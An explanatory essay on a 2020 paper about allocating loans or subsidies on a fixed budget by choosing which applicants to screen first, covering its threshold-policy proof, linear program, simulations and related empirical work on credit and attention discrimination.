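# Sharad Goel's Work on Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition

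## How can unequal information lead to unequal decisions?

Fair allocation through selective information acquisition is a method for dividing a scarce resource, such as loans or subsidies, when the decision maker knows much more about some people than about others. The decision maker first spends part of the budget on learning more about certain applicants, using the method to choose which ones. William Cai, Johann Gaebler, Nikhil Garg and Sharad Goel, all then at Stanford University, introduced it in *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (2020), a paper for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Goel is now a professor of public policy at Harvard Kennedy School, where he applies computer science to questions such as criminal justice reform and the equitable design of algorithms.

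The paper is motivated by people who would repay a loan but cannot show that they would. Cai and colleagues write that about one in seven US households has an unmet demand for small loans, and that banks often turn these households away because they have little or no formal credit history. Most have a regular income and usually pay their bills on time, so many would probably be safe borrowers, but banks need more time and money to check people without a conventional financial record. These households are also disproportionately Black and Hispanic.

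The one-in-seven figure comes from a June 2017 survey of more than 35,000 households by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC, 2018), the agency that insures US bank deposits. In the 2023 edition, 15.7% of households had no mainstream credit, down from 20.0% in 2017, according to an FDIC announcement reposted by Compliance Alliance. These households probably had no credit score either. The share without mainstream credit was 28.6% among Black households and 11.2% among White ones (FDIC, 2024). Unlike unmet demand, this measure includes households that don't want to borrow, and most may not. *Access to Credit and Finance*, Lloro's slides on the survey, reports that only about one in six households without mainstream credit in 2017 showed interest in having it. About three in four of them stayed current on their bills, which is some evidence of creditworthiness that a credit score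 misses.

Picture, then, a public lender with a fixed budget and more applicants than it can fund. It cares about the good that its loans do, and it has to judge that good in advance. The expected utility of a loan is the average social benefit, in dollars, of giving it to a particular applicant, judged on what the lender knows about that applicant. Screening means paying to learn more before deciding, for example by collecting someone's record of electricity and phone payments. Allocation means giving the loan. An applicant can go through screening and still get nothing, and because both activities draw on one budget, every dollar that goes into screening is a dollar less to lend. Once the screening is over, the lender funds everyone whose expected utility lies above some cutoff, with a lottery for people exactly at it. (The next section gives the formal version.)

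### An illustration with two groups

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each contain 100 applicants. In both groups, half the applicants repay with probability 90% and half with probability 30%, so the groups are equally creditworthy. In group A, credit histories let the lender distinguish the stronger applicants from the weaker ones. In group B, nobody has a credit history, so the lender must use the group's average of 60% as its estimate for every member. If every repaid loan does the same good and every default the same harm, ranking applicants by their chance of repaying also ranks them by expected utility, so the lender can set its cutoff as a repayment probability.

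With a cutoff of 70%, the lender approves half of A and none of B, rejecting 50 people in B who each have a 90% chance of repaying. With a cutoff of 50%, the lender still approves half of A but now approves all of B, including 50 people who are more likely to default than repay.

The same gap in the records hurts group B at one cutoff and favors it at the other, and the cutoff depends on the budget. The 70% cutoff corresponds to a budget of 50 loans, and the 50% cutoff to a budget of 150. With 50 loans, a lender who could see everyone's type would face 100 equally strong applicants, and a lottery among them would give about 25 loans to each group. Without that information, group B gets none. With 150 loans, the informed lender would fund all 100 strong applicants and 50 of the 100 weak ones, or about 75 people in each group. Missing information raises group B's total from 75 loans to 100.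 Poor information therefore hurts a group when the resource is scarce and can help it when the resource is plentiful. The extra loans may not benefit borrowers who default, and Cai and colleagues count default as a social loss in their experiments because it may bring further financial distress.

With 50 loans, the lender can expect 45 repayments whether or not it knows which applicants in group B are strong, and with 150 loans it can expect 105 either way. Lacking that information lowers the total only when the number of loans is between 50 and 150. With 100 loans, for instance, the lender funds the 50 strong applicants in A and draws 50 people from B by lottery, for 75 expected repayments instead of the 90 it could expect with full information. A lender that has 50 loans to make and looks only at the total may therefore have no reason to notice that group B gets nothing, let alone to spend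 money on finding out more.

Accurate scores do not prevent this. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, illustrate this with redlining, the illegal practice of denying credit by neighborhood. Suppose a bank wants to limit its lending to minority applicants. It can base its risk estimates on neighborhood alone and ignore each applicant's income and credit history. As long as majority and minority applicants from the same neighborhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, which means that people with the same score default equally often in both groups. The bank can then use these scores to reject creditworthy minority applicants who live in riskier neighborhoods. Group B's 60% is likewise exactly right for the group as a whole but wrong for every person in it.

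Corbett-Davies and Goel add, as part of their wider criticism of mathematical definitions of fairness, that an inexperienced designer can produce the same effect without malice by leaving important predictors out of a risk model. The redlining bank ignores available information, whereas the lender in the 2020 paper would have to pay for it, but in both cases a creditworthy applicant loses the loan. Cai and colleagues also mention government subsidies in countries where much work is informal and household wealth is hard to verify. An agency that gives money only to families who are clearly in need will systematically miss poor families whose finances are harder to check.

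### Evidence from mortgages, rentals and hiring

Cai and colleagues do not estimate how much of the disparity in actual lending arises this way. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, do so for US mortgages. They linked credit records on 50 million anonymized consumers from TransUnion, a credit bureau, to property deeds, data on lenders and a marketing dataset with socioeconomic details. They could then check how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, had predicted later default in different groups. Because nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage, Blattner and Nelson looked at how applicants kept up with their other loans, such as car loans. They had found that this measure closely tracks mortgage default among approved borrowers.

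The scores predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority and low-income applicants, as measured by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid. Lenders may not use race in the scoring formula, but the gap hardly narrowed when Blattner and Nelson trained a separate model for each group or gave disadvantaged groups more weight in training. More advanced machine learning did no better. Roughly half of the gap came from the credit files, which covered fewer loans or fewer years, showed more past defaults or contained less variety of accounts. The rest was mainly among applicants whose files showed no default. Missing payday-loan records did not explain it, and Blattner and Nelson's evidence suggests that default is inherently harder to predict for these borrowers, perhaps because their incomes are more exposed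 to the business cycle. More screening may therefore fill out a thin file, but it cannot remove uncertainty about future recessions.

Blattner and Nelson studied how noisy credit scores lead to rejected mortgages by modeling a lender who combines the score with other signals to decide whether to approve an applicant. To learn about applicants at the edge of approval, they used the fact that banks lend more freely just before examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law meant to make banks serve their whole local community. In the fitted model, the standard deviation of the noise in scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. Blattner and Nelson then simulated a market with equally precise scores for everyone, without changing each group's true default risk. Gaps in approval rates and in the efficiency of lending shrank by up to half. Nearly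 half of the extra approvals for minority applicants came from fewer rejections of people to whom it made economic sense to lend.

"Up to half" is a simulated result, and the model leaves out interest rates, so its lender can only approve or reject applicants, while a real lender might approve a doubtful applicant at a higher rate. Even allowing generously for these limits, differences in information seem to explain a large part of the mortgage gap. These differences may also sustain themselves because, as Blattner and Nelson point out, people who cannot borrow now build less of a credit record.

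The lender in that model uses whatever information it receives, but in practice decision makers also choose how much to find out, such as whether to open a résumé. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *Attention Discrimination*, measured this choice in three field experiments. They emailed replies to real apartment and job advertisements from fictitious applicants, with a link to each applicant's details. They randomly gave each applicant a name typical of the majority or of an ethnic minority, and used software to record which landlords and employers clicked the link.

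| Market | Advertisements answered with a link | Opened for majority name | Opened for minority name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech apartments | 762 | 33% | 41% |
| Czech jobs | 274 | 63% | 47% (Asian), 66% (Roma) |
| German jobs | 745 | 81% | 75% (Turkish) |

In Germany the link led to a fake server error, so an interested employer had to write back and ask for the résumé again. Employers did so for 31% of applicants with majority names and 19% of those with Turkish names, so the gap widened when looking took more effort. Mentioning 18 months of job hunting in the email also reduced the share of employers who tried the link, from 83% to 73%.

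Bartoš and colleagues found that employers looked less closely at most minority applicants than at majority applicants, while landlords looked more closely at minority applicants. Both looked more closely where doing so could change their decision. Hiring was a "cherry-picking" market, where most applicants fail. Czech employers invited only 14% of majority applicants and 6% of minority applicants to an interview. When nearly everyone falls short, a group with a worse reputation seems further from the cutoff, so reading its résumés seems less worthwhile. Renting was a "lemon-dropping" market, where most applicants succeed. Landlords who knew only an applicant's name invited 78% of majority applicants and 41% of minority applicants to a viewing. They were already likely to invite majority applicants, so learning more was most useful for minority applicants, who were close calls.

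Information also changed more decisions in borderline cases. Adding a sentence to the email that mentioned a steady job and a high school education raised invitations for minority names by 8 percentage points. The increase was 15 points if the sentence mentioned a college degree. The added sentence made no difference for the majority name.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not establish it. Landlords and employers differ in many ways besides how selective they are, as Bartoš and colleagues acknowledge, and a name can suggest social background as well as ethnicity. Employers also invited Roma applicants less often than majority applicants but opened both groups' résumés equally often, whereas the theory predicts that Roma applicants would receive less attention. The journal version, *Attention Discrimination* (2016), reports the same contrast between jobs and housing.

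Cai and colleagues recommend screening people when the information could move them across the cutoff, which is much the same logic behind the landlords' clicks. Their lender, though, is trying to maximize social benefit. That aim alone does not guarantee that everyone will be considered for screening. If a group looks so unpromising that screening would rarely lift anyone in it above the cutoff, a lender that follows the rule will leave the group unexamined, much as the employers left the résumés unopened, unless it also wants some of the benefit to go to that group.

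## How does the method choose whom to screen?

Cai and colleagues illustrate the method with a lender who has $2,000 and 13 applicants. A loan costs $400 to provide, and screening a person costs $50. Five applicants have full credit histories. A loan to any of them has an expected utility of $750, and screening them would reveal nothing new. The other eight have no credit history. Each has a 50% chance of being someone for whom a loan is worth $1,000 and a 50% chance of being someone for whom it is worth nothing, so a loan to any of them has an expected utility of $500. Screening reveals which type a person is.

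A lender that screens no one funds the five people with credit histories, which uses up the $2,000 and yields 5 × $750 = $3,750 in benefit. If it instead screens the other eight people, it spends $400 and expects to find four good borrowers. Lending to those four uses up the remaining $1,600 and yields 4 × $1,000 = $4,000, which is $250 more benefit from one fewer loan.

The paper does not calculate the benefit per dollar, but its figures allow us to. Lending directly to someone with a credit history returns $750 for $400, or 1.875 per dollar. Screening someone without one costs $50 and leads to a $400 loan half the time, so the average outlay is $250 and the average benefit is $500, or 2.00 per dollar. This advantage is small enough that if screening cost more than about $66.67 a person, the lender would do better to fund the five people with credit histories. The result also depends on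 how much screening reveals. If it showed that lending would return $900 for half of the eight people without credit histories and $100 for the other half, the average would still be $500, but screening all eight would yield only $3,600, less than lending to the five.

Cai and colleagues point out that the better policy gives more loans to the group that looked worse at the start. They do not mention that it also cuts loans to people with credit histories from five to zero.

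### The model

For each applicant i, let U_i be the true social value of a loan, which the lender cannot observe in advance. Before screening, the lender has only μ_i, the expected value of U_i given the information already on file. If it pays the screening cost c_S, it learns more and replaces μ_i with a new estimate, D_i. The lender does not know D_i beforehand, but Cai and colleagues assume that it knows the distribution, meaning how likely each possible value is. For the eight people without credit histories, μ_i is $500 and D_i is $1,000 or $0 with equal probability. For the other five, D_i is certain to be $750.

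The average of D_i must equal μ_i, because a lender that expected screening to raise its estimate would already have raised it. Screening therefore spreads out a group's estimates without raising their average, and the lender gains by lending to the people with the highest estimates.

Each loan costs c_A. The lender picks a probability p_i of screening each applicant, and a rule for giving out loans once the results are in. It wants the largest possible expected sum of U_i over the people it funds, and its total spending on screening and loans must stay within a budget B on average. It can also set a group minimum, Λ_j, which is the least total expected utility that group j must receive. (Cai and colleagues call this a diversity constraint, and a minimum number of loans would work as well.)

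Requiring the budget to hold only on average loosens it considerably. The number of good borrowers among the eight is random, and about 36% of the time there are five or more, in which case a lender that funds them all overspends by at least $400. Cai and colleagues think that agencies often have this kind of flexibility, and some surely do. A lender with a hard cap could still screen all eight, fund at most four good borrowers and offer any remaining loans to people with credit histories. That would yield about $3,863 on average, so screening would still do better, but by less than half the original margin.

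### Why a cutoff is enough

When screening ends, the lender has one estimate per applicant, which is D_i for those it screened and μ_i for everyone else. Cai and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that if the problem has a solution, some threshold policy (a cutoff, with a lottery for people exactly at it) is optimal. The lottery is necessary because unscreened applicants often share an estimate, like the five at $750, and without it the lender would have to fund all of them or none.

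The proof is an exchange argument. Take any rival rule that costs the same on average as the threshold policy. Wherever the threshold policy lends and the rival does not, the applicant's estimate is at or above the cutoff. Wherever the rival lends and the threshold policy does not, the estimate is at or below it. Switching from the rival to the threshold policy thus moves money from people worth at most the cutoff to people worth at least the cutoff, and the total benefit cannot fall. In Lemma 4 of the appendix, T_i and A_i stand for the chance that applicant i gets a loan under the threshold policy and under the rival, c_i for the cost of that loan, and t for the cutoff in benefit per dollar:

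```
E[ Σ (T_i − A_i) · U_i ]  ≥  t · E[ Σ c_i · (T_i − A_i) ]
```

If the two rules cost the same, the right-hand side is zero, so the threshold policy produces at least as much utility as the other rule. When the costs c_i differ between applicants, the lender ranks people by expected utility per dollar, as someone filling a knapsack would start with the items worth most per pound.

A second lemma shows that for every achievable level of spending, some threshold policy matches it. The lender lowers the cutoff until it would spend too much, then uses the lottery to spend exactly the target amount. With group minimums, Cai and colleagues apply the exchange within each group separately. Each group's costs stay the same and its benefit cannot fall, so every minimum still holds, though different groups may have different cutoffs.

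### The linear program

If the lender commits to a cutoff before screening anyone and lends to everyone above it, one applicant's result doesn't affect anyone else's loan. This requires a budget that holds on average rather than as a hard cap. Under a hard cap of, say, four loans, a fifth good borrower would have to compete with the other four, and the lender could no longer consider each applicant separately.

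With the cutoff in place, the lender can compute three numbers for each applicant in advance:

- q_i is the probability that screening would put the applicant above the cutoff.
- e_i is the expected utility of the loan if that happens.
- o_i is the chance of a loan without screening. It is 1 if μ_i is above the cutoff, 0 if μ_i is below it, and the lottery probability if μ_i is exactly at it.

An applicant contributes q_i · e_i to the expected benefit if screened and o_i · μ_i if not. The best screening probabilities for this cutoff solve the following problem:

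```
maximize    Σ [ q_i · e_i · p_i  +  o_i · μ_i · (1 − p_i) ]

subject to  Σ [ c_S · p_i  +  c_A · q_i · p_i  +  c_A · o_i · (1 − p_i) ]  ≤  B

            Σ over group j [ q_i · e_i · p_i  +  o_i · μ_i · (1 − p_i) ]  ≥  Λ_j

            0 ≤ p_i ≤ 1
```

The p_i are the only unknowns, and the objective and constraints are all linear in them. The problem is therefore a linear program, and fast methods for solving linear programs have existed for decades.

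Under these formulas, the method picks borderline applicants because screening can help only if a result could move someone across the cutoff. Otherwise, q_i equals o_i, the expected benefit is the same either way, and screening only wastes c_S. A result can help by raising someone above the cutoff, or by moving someone below it, which frees the money for a better loan. Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation*, later proved a similar result for screening that reveals the true outcome.

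When there are no group minimums and the cutoff is the best one, the rule for someone below the cutoff can be simplified, although Cai and colleagues do not write it this way. Screening is worthwhile if the average amount by which the new estimate would exceed the cutoff is more than the screening money could earn elsewhere. Results that would not put the estimate above the cutoff count as zero in this average. With a cutoff of $750 in the example, a good result exceeds the cutoff by $250 and happens half the time, so the average is $125. Screening is worthwhile because the lender would earn only 50 × 1.875 = $93.75 by putting the $50 into direct loans. The break-even cost is again $66.67.

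This rule closely resembles Martin Weitzman's 1979 solution to what is now called Pandora's box problem. A searcher pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and may keep one prize. Weitzman gave each box a reservation value, chosen so that the average amount by which the prize exceeds it (counting zero when it doesn't) equals the cost of opening the box. The searcher opens boxes from the highest reservation value down and stops once a prize already found exceeds the reservation value of every unopened box. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) surveys the research that followed.

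In Weitzman's version, the searcher has to open a box before taking it. If the searcher may also take a closed box, which corresponds to lending without screening, the problem becomes NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can solve every large case exactly in reasonable time. Beyhaghi and Cai report that efficient approximations exist. Cai and colleagues allow lending without screening, but their problem is still easy to solve, largely because applicants do not have to compete for a single prize when the budget only has to hold on average.

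### The search over cutoffs

The linear program needs a cutoff to start from, and the lender does not yet know the right one. Cai and colleagues therefore try many combinations of cutoff and lottery probability, solve the linear program for each, and keep the best result. Doing this by hand for a few cutoffs in the 13-applicant example, with one cutoff for everybody, gives:

| Cutoff | Chance of a loan at the cutoff | Expected loans to people with credit histories | People screened | Expected total benefit |
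|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | none at cutoff | no affordable policy | no affordable policy | no affordable policy |
| $750 | 100% | 5 | 0 | $3,750 |
| $750 | 50% | 2.5 | 4 | $3,875 |
| $800 | none at cutoff | 0 | 8 | $4,000 |

At a cutoff of $400, the lender must lend to so many people that even the cheapest policy costs $4,000. At $800, it lends only to people it has screened and found to be good borrowers.

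This search finds the best policy only on the grid of values tried, so a finer grid might find a better one, although Cai and colleagues describe the result as globally optimal. Computation is a bigger problem. Each group has its own cutoff and lottery probability, so the search grows exponentially with the number of groups. With 20 values for each cutoff and each probability, one group requires 400 linear programs, two require 160,000 and three require 64 million.

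The appendix gives a faster variant for cases where screening one group would reveal nothing new, perhaps because its members already have complete credit histories. The linear program can then solve directly for that group's chances of a loan, along with the other group's screening probabilities. The search covers only the other group's cutoff and lottery, so two groups again need 400 programs instead of 160,000. Cai and colleagues use this variant in their experiments, where it takes a few seconds for each set of parameters.

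The same trick can be extended beyond its use in the paper. If each D_i has a limited number of possible values, the chance of a loan after each possible result can also be an unknown, and one larger linear program then finds the best policy without a search. The exponential growth therefore comes from the published procedure, not the problem itself, so a lender with ten groups can still use the method.

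### Group minimums and the Pareto frontier

The $4,000 policy leaves nothing for the five people with credit histories. Suppose the lender requires that they receive at least $1,500 of expected utility. It can give each of them a 40% chance of a loan, or two loans on average, for $800. With the remaining $1,200, it can screen each of the other eight with probability 60% and fund the 2.4 good borrowers it expects to find. Total expected utility is then $3,900, so the minimum costs society $100. A minimum of $3,000 would cost society $200.

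Raising this minimum step by step traces out the Pareto frontier, the set of policies under which no group's benefit can rise without lowering the total or another group's benefit. Cai and colleagues recommend computing the whole frontier instead of a single policy. Building a preference for certain groups into U_i would require decision makers to agree on how much extra a loan to each group is worth before they could interpret the results. With the frontier, people who disagree can at least see the tradeoffs each choice involves.

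Screening matters more when the minimum protects the group that the lender knows little about. Say that exactly $2,000 of benefit must go to the eight people without credit histories. A lender that cannot screen has to make four loans to them blindly, which leaves money for one loan to someone with a credit history and gives a total of $2,750. With screening, the lender gets the same $2,000 by checking four people and funding the two good borrowers it expects, for $1,000 in all. The other $1,000 pays for 2.5 loans on average to people with credit histories, and the total is $3,875. (The appendix confirms that threshold policies are still sufficient when a group must receive an exact amount instead of a minimum.)

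### Assumptions about the lender and the applicants

The most demanding assumption is that the lender knows the distribution of D_i. Cai and colleagues suggest learning it by first screening a small random sample of applicants. That would show what their records look like, such as how many pay their electricity bills on time. But D_i is an estimate of a loan's value given those records, so the lender also has to know how well paying electricity bills predicts repaying a loan. That requires data on people with such records who received loans, which will be scarce for a group that banks have long turned away. In the example, mistaking a $900 borrower for a $1,000 one would make screening look worthwhile when it isn't.

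Other papers assume less advance knowledge. In *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2022) call known distributions an unrealistic assumption in a related problem, where someone has a single good to give away and can pay to verify applicants' claims. Their decision maker knows only limits on each applicant's value or average value, and picks the rule with the best worst case. A lender could do something similar, though planning for the worst case might lead it to screen very little. In *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, a later paper with Goel, Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022) avoid the need for advance knowledge in another way. Their developer buys training data from different groups on a fixed budget and learns along the way how much each group's data improves the model. The procedure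 comes close to the best possible result in a variety of simulations, but it determines how much data to buy from each group, not which person to investigate.

Screening in the 2020 model is also a single yes-or-no step. Cai and colleagues defend this because many institutions work that way, but a lender might prefer to look at phone bills first and ask for bank statements only if the bills look promising. The problem may still have a simple solution when checks are staged. Beyhaghi and Cai describe a version of Pandora's box in which the searcher inspects each box in several stages and can abandon it at any point. The best policy is to update a box's reservation value after each stage and continue with whichever box has the highest.

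In the 2020 model, applicants neither lie nor change their behavior to look better. If they did, the advice about whom to screen could change. Erlanson and Kleiner (2024), in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, study a decision maker who relies on what applicants report about themselves and can check fewer people than there are places to give out, as might happen with work permits for skilled immigrants. Under the best rule, applicants with strong reports win places, and the decision maker checks some of these winners at random. Anyone caught lying gets nothing. The remaining places go into a lottery, which gives people with weak cases as good a chance if they are honest as if they lie. Checks go to likely winners because a person who was going to lose anyway has nothing to fear from a check. In the 2020 model, checks go to borderline cases because their purpose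 is to inform the lender. A lender that screens by asking applicants for their own documents would probably need both kinds of check.

Applicants may game the kind of data that might replace a credit history. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) built a smartphone app in Kenya that imitated digital lenders, which score people by how they use their phones. The app paid participants if it classified them as, for example, high earners. When participants learned how the scoring worked, the predictive performance of standard scoring rules fell by 17% on average, compared with 6% for rules trained to anticipate manipulation. The loss might be smaller for a lender of the kind that Cai and colleagues imagine, because the app predicted traits such as income rather than loan repayment, and a year of paid electricity bills is harder to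 fake than a burst of text messages. Still, any gaming makes screening less informative than the lender thinks.

Finally, the lender wants to maximize social welfare. A bank could run the same algorithm with its own expected profit in place of U_i, but it would then ignore most of a loan's value to a household that can't borrow elsewhere, and it might fail to screen many people whom a public lender would check.

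## How much does selective screening gain, and when is it worth the cost?

Cai and colleagues tried the method in two simulations, one with invented applicants and one with real borrowers' records. In both, a loan does $1,000 of good if the borrower repays and $200 of harm if the borrower defaults. A loan to someone with repayment probability x therefore has an expected utility of 1,200x − 200 dollars, which is $400 at 50% and $640 at 70%. Each loan uses $1,000 of the budget. The lender can screen only the targeted group, which it knows less about and may want to give more of the benefit. It already knows all it can about everyone else.

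### Invented applicants

The first simulation has 500 applicants, half of them in the targeted group, and a budget of $50,000, so the lender can make at most 50 loans. Before screening, the lender's estimates of the chance of repayment average 50% in the targeted group and 70% in the other. Cai and colleagues ran four cases, combining a screening cost of $25 or $100 with information of high or low value. Screening typically moves a 50% estimate by about 20 percentage points when the information is high-value and 10 points when it is low-value.

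Doubling the spread changes the economics by much more than a factor of two. The paper's distributions imply that a targeted applicant who starts at 50% has about a 19% chance of turning out at least as safe as the average person in the other group if information is of high value, and about a 2% chance if it is of low value. Dividing the screening cost by that chance gives the average price of finding one such borrower:

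| | $25 screening | $100 screening |
|---|---|---|
| High-value information | about $130 | about $530 |
| Low-value information | about $1,300 | about $5,100 |

Cai and colleagues traced the Pareto frontier by varying the benefit the targeted group had to receive. They compared the results with those of a lender that cannot screen. That lender funds the targeted applicants with the best initial estimates until it meets the requirement, then spends the rest of its money on the other group.

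Screening was useful when information was either valuable or cheap, which was every case except the $100 check that reveals little. The $25 low-value check helps even at $1,300 per safe borrower because the lender does not have to find someone at 70%. It can check people who are already close to the targeted group's cutoff, where a small change in the estimate can decide the loan.

The advantage of screening grew as the requirement rose. A lender that cannot screen soon runs out of targeted applicants with good initial estimates and has to fund riskier ones, even though a cheap check would find safer borrowers in the same group. When information was valuable and cheap, the lender could direct a substantial share of the benefit to the targeted group with little loss in total benefit.

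### Real borrowers

For the second simulation, Cai and colleagues used the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank borrowers, 700 of them creditworthy. The targeted group was the 28% labeled as not owning their homes. Of these, 60% were creditworthy, compared with 74% of the rest. The lender had $150,000, and screening a person cost $100. Without screening, the lender knew only the 60% average for the targeted group. With screening, it learned a person's own estimated probability of being creditworthy, calculated from everything in the dataset.

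When the targeted group had to receive $50,000 of benefit, the best policy without screening produced $102,000 in total and the best policy with screening produced $119,000, or 17% more. The policy without screening does worse because a loan to a random member of the targeted group is worth only 0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × $200 = $520 on average, so meeting the requirement takes about 96 loans, or 64% of the budget. The other 54 loans go to the safest people in the other group and yield the remaining $52,000, or about $965 each.

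With screening, the other group's benefit rises to $69,000. At about $965 of benefit per loan, the increase takes about 18 more loans, so screening must have cut the cost of meeting the $50,000 requirement from $96,000 to roughly $78,000. If a check could reveal for certain who would repay, the lender would need only about 83 checks and 50 loans, for a total of $58,000. Screening with the dataset's information therefore achieves a little under half the savings possible with perfect information.

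Non-homeowners, the targeted group, get the same benefit from fewer loans when the lender can screen. They receive about 96 loans without screening and fewer than 80 with it. About 38 of the 96 unscreened loans would go to people who default, and screening removes many of these. Someone who judges the lender by how many loans it makes to non-homeowners would see a cut of at least a sixth.

### Doubts about the German Credit result

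The information gap in this simulation is artificial. The dataset holds the same details about everyone, but Cai and colleagues hid them for one group and assumed that $100 would recover them all. A real lender usually knows something about an applicant without a credit history, such as age or occupation, so a check would add less information. A few months of phone bills may also reveal less than a complete bank file.

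The estimates come from a logistic regression, a standard model for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, that Cai and colleagues fitted to all 1,000 people. They calculated the benefits from the model's scores for those same people. This makes the model look better than it is, because it has picked up some chance patterns in the data. With 20 variables and 1,000 people the exaggeration is probably modest, but holding back part of the data for testing would have avoided it.

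The result is sensitive to the dollar values, which are assumptions. If a default did $1,000 of harm instead of $200, a blind loan to the targeted group would be worth only $200. Meeting the $50,000 requirement would then take 250 blind loans, more than the budget can fund, so screening would be the only way to meet it. If a default did no harm, 83 blind loans would be enough. The budget also excludes repayments, though a real lender can lend the same $1,000 again once it is repaid.

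The dataset also has faults, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, lists the main ones. The loans date from 1973 to 1975. The sample includes only people who received loans, so it omits the rejected applicants, who matter most here. It also contains a far higher share of bad loans than the bank normally had. The extra defaults make blind lending look worse than it was, which overstates the gain from screening. But a pool that included rejected applicants would probably be more varied, which would increase the gain.

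The labels are also wrong. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release that draws on work by the statistician Ulrike Grömping, warns of "severe errors in the coding information" in the version that most researchers use. One of the errors affects the targeted group. The original release lists the three housing codes as rent, own and for free, while the corrected release lists them as for free, rent and own. If the codes line up in that order, the 28% whom Cai and colleagues took for non-homeowners owned their homes or lived in them rent-free, and the supposed homeowners were renters.

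The correction appeared on November 28, 2019, ten weeks before the conference, so it's understandable that Cai and colleagues missed it. The correction doesn't change the 17%, since the simulation requires only two groups with different rates of creditworthiness, but the result is no longer about people who lack a house.

Neither simulation involved checking real applicants, which is the only way to measure what matters most, how far a record of rent, electricity or phone payments changes the estimate. A lender could measure this by randomly assigning applicants without credit histories to three groups. It would judge the first group on existing records, check a random selection of the second, and check the people the algorithm picks in the third. It would also have to lend to some people whose records look poor, because otherwise it would never learn whether the checks had correctly predicted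 repayment for them.

### When screening reveals the truth

Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, who cite the 2020 paper, study a simpler kind of screening, in which a visit shows with certainty whether a household is poor or a field has landmines. The decision maker starts with a risk score, meaning the probability that someone is in need, and can help a fixed share of the population and check another fixed share.

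The best policy divides people into three bands by risk score. Those in the top band get help without a check, those in the middle band are checked and get help if they need it, and the rest get neither. The proof uses swaps, much like the 2020 proof. Suppose the decision maker gives help directly to one person and checks another whose risk is higher. Swapping them leaves the expected number of needy people helped unchanged, but the check now falls on someone less likely to need help, which lowers spending. The decision maker can use the savings to help someone else.

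Suppose 1,000 people have risk scores spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and there are 350 grants. Without checks, the decision maker funds everyone above 65%, and about 289 grants reach people in need. With 350 checks, the paper's formula sets the middle band at 55.6% to 90.6%. The decision maker funds the 94 people above the band without checking them, checks the 350 people in it, and funds the 256 found to be in need. About 346 grants then reach people in need.

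Without checks, the decision maker would have to give 444 grants, funding everyone above 55.6%, to help as many needy people. The 350 checks therefore save 94 grants, and are worth their cost if a check costs less than about 27% of a grant.

If checks and grants come out of one budget, as in the 2020 model, the boundary between checking people and funding them directly depends only on costs. With c_s as the cost of a check and c_a as the cost of a grant, it lies at a risk score of

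```
1 − c_s / c_a
```

If a check costs $100 and a grant is $1,000, the boundary for checking is a score of 90%. Funding someone with that score without a check wastes $1,000 one time in ten, so a check saves $100 on average, which is what it costs. Above 90%, a check costs more than it saves. A larger budget allows checks on people with lower scores. If the budget cannot cover everyone above 90%, the decision maker should check nobody and fund the people with the highest scores.

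The formula may leave much less room for screening the small loans that motivated the 2020 paper, because a check may cost about as much for a small loan as for a large one. A $50 check puts the boundary at 99% for a $5,000 grant but at 50% for a $100 grant. The exact boundary would differ for loans, because a check on a borrower can prevent the harm of a default as well as the waste of money, but leaves some doubt about whether the borrower will repay.

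Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tried their policy on two real datasets. The first divides part of Colombia into squares of 500 by 500 meters, some of them contaminated with landmines. They trained a model on 14 municipalities and tested it on another, Granada, where about 10% of the 773 squares were contaminated. The decision maker could clear 10% of the squares and check another 10%. The results also include two rules of thumb for choosing which squares to check:

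| Squares checked | Share of clearance that went to contaminated squares |
|---|---|
| None | 36.7% |
| Those just below the no-screening cutoff | 57.1% |
| Those centered on the cutoff | 63.3% |
| The optimal band | 69.6% |

(The paper's main text gives the starting figure as 39%.) The gain is about one more contaminated square cleared for every three checks. The table also shows that the advice to screen borderline cases is incomplete. In the worst case, checking people just below the old cutoff achieves nothing, because each check that confirms a need uses up a grant that would otherwise have gone to someone with a higher score.

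The second dataset covers 1.6 million people from a 2018 US census survey. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues describe the task as finding people with low incomes, and report that checking 30% of people raised the share of correct choices from 65% to 80%. However, their model predicts which people have incomes above $50,000 (37% of the sample), so the experiment found better-off people instead. The method would work the same way for finding people with low incomes, but the percentages would be different.

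Checking people at random raised accuracy much less than targeted checks did, from 35% to 39% for landmines and from 60% to 65% for incomes. The comparison is not quite fair, because the random version ranked people with a simpler model than the one used for the headline results. But targeted checks helped with all three models Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tried, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

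These tests are stronger than the German Credit one because the researchers evaluated the models on data they had not used for fitting and counted true outcomes instead of estimated ones. But the checks were free and did not reduce the number of grants, so the percentages describe what screening can achieve, not whether it is the best use of the money. The decision maker also had no minimum to meet for any group and aimed only to help as many needy people as possible, and the results don't show which groups gained.

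### Better information or more loans?

Money spent on screening could instead be used to help more people. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2024) compares the two uses with the prediction-access ratio, the gain from a small expansion of a program divided by the gain from a small improvement in its predictions. If the program's benefits follow a bell curve, the ratio is roughly the square root of the share of variation that the predictions explain, divided by the share of people the program can reach. For a program that reaches 10% of people with predictions that explain 25% of the variation, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Improving the predictions would then gain more per dollar only if it cost less than a fifth as much as a comparable expansion.

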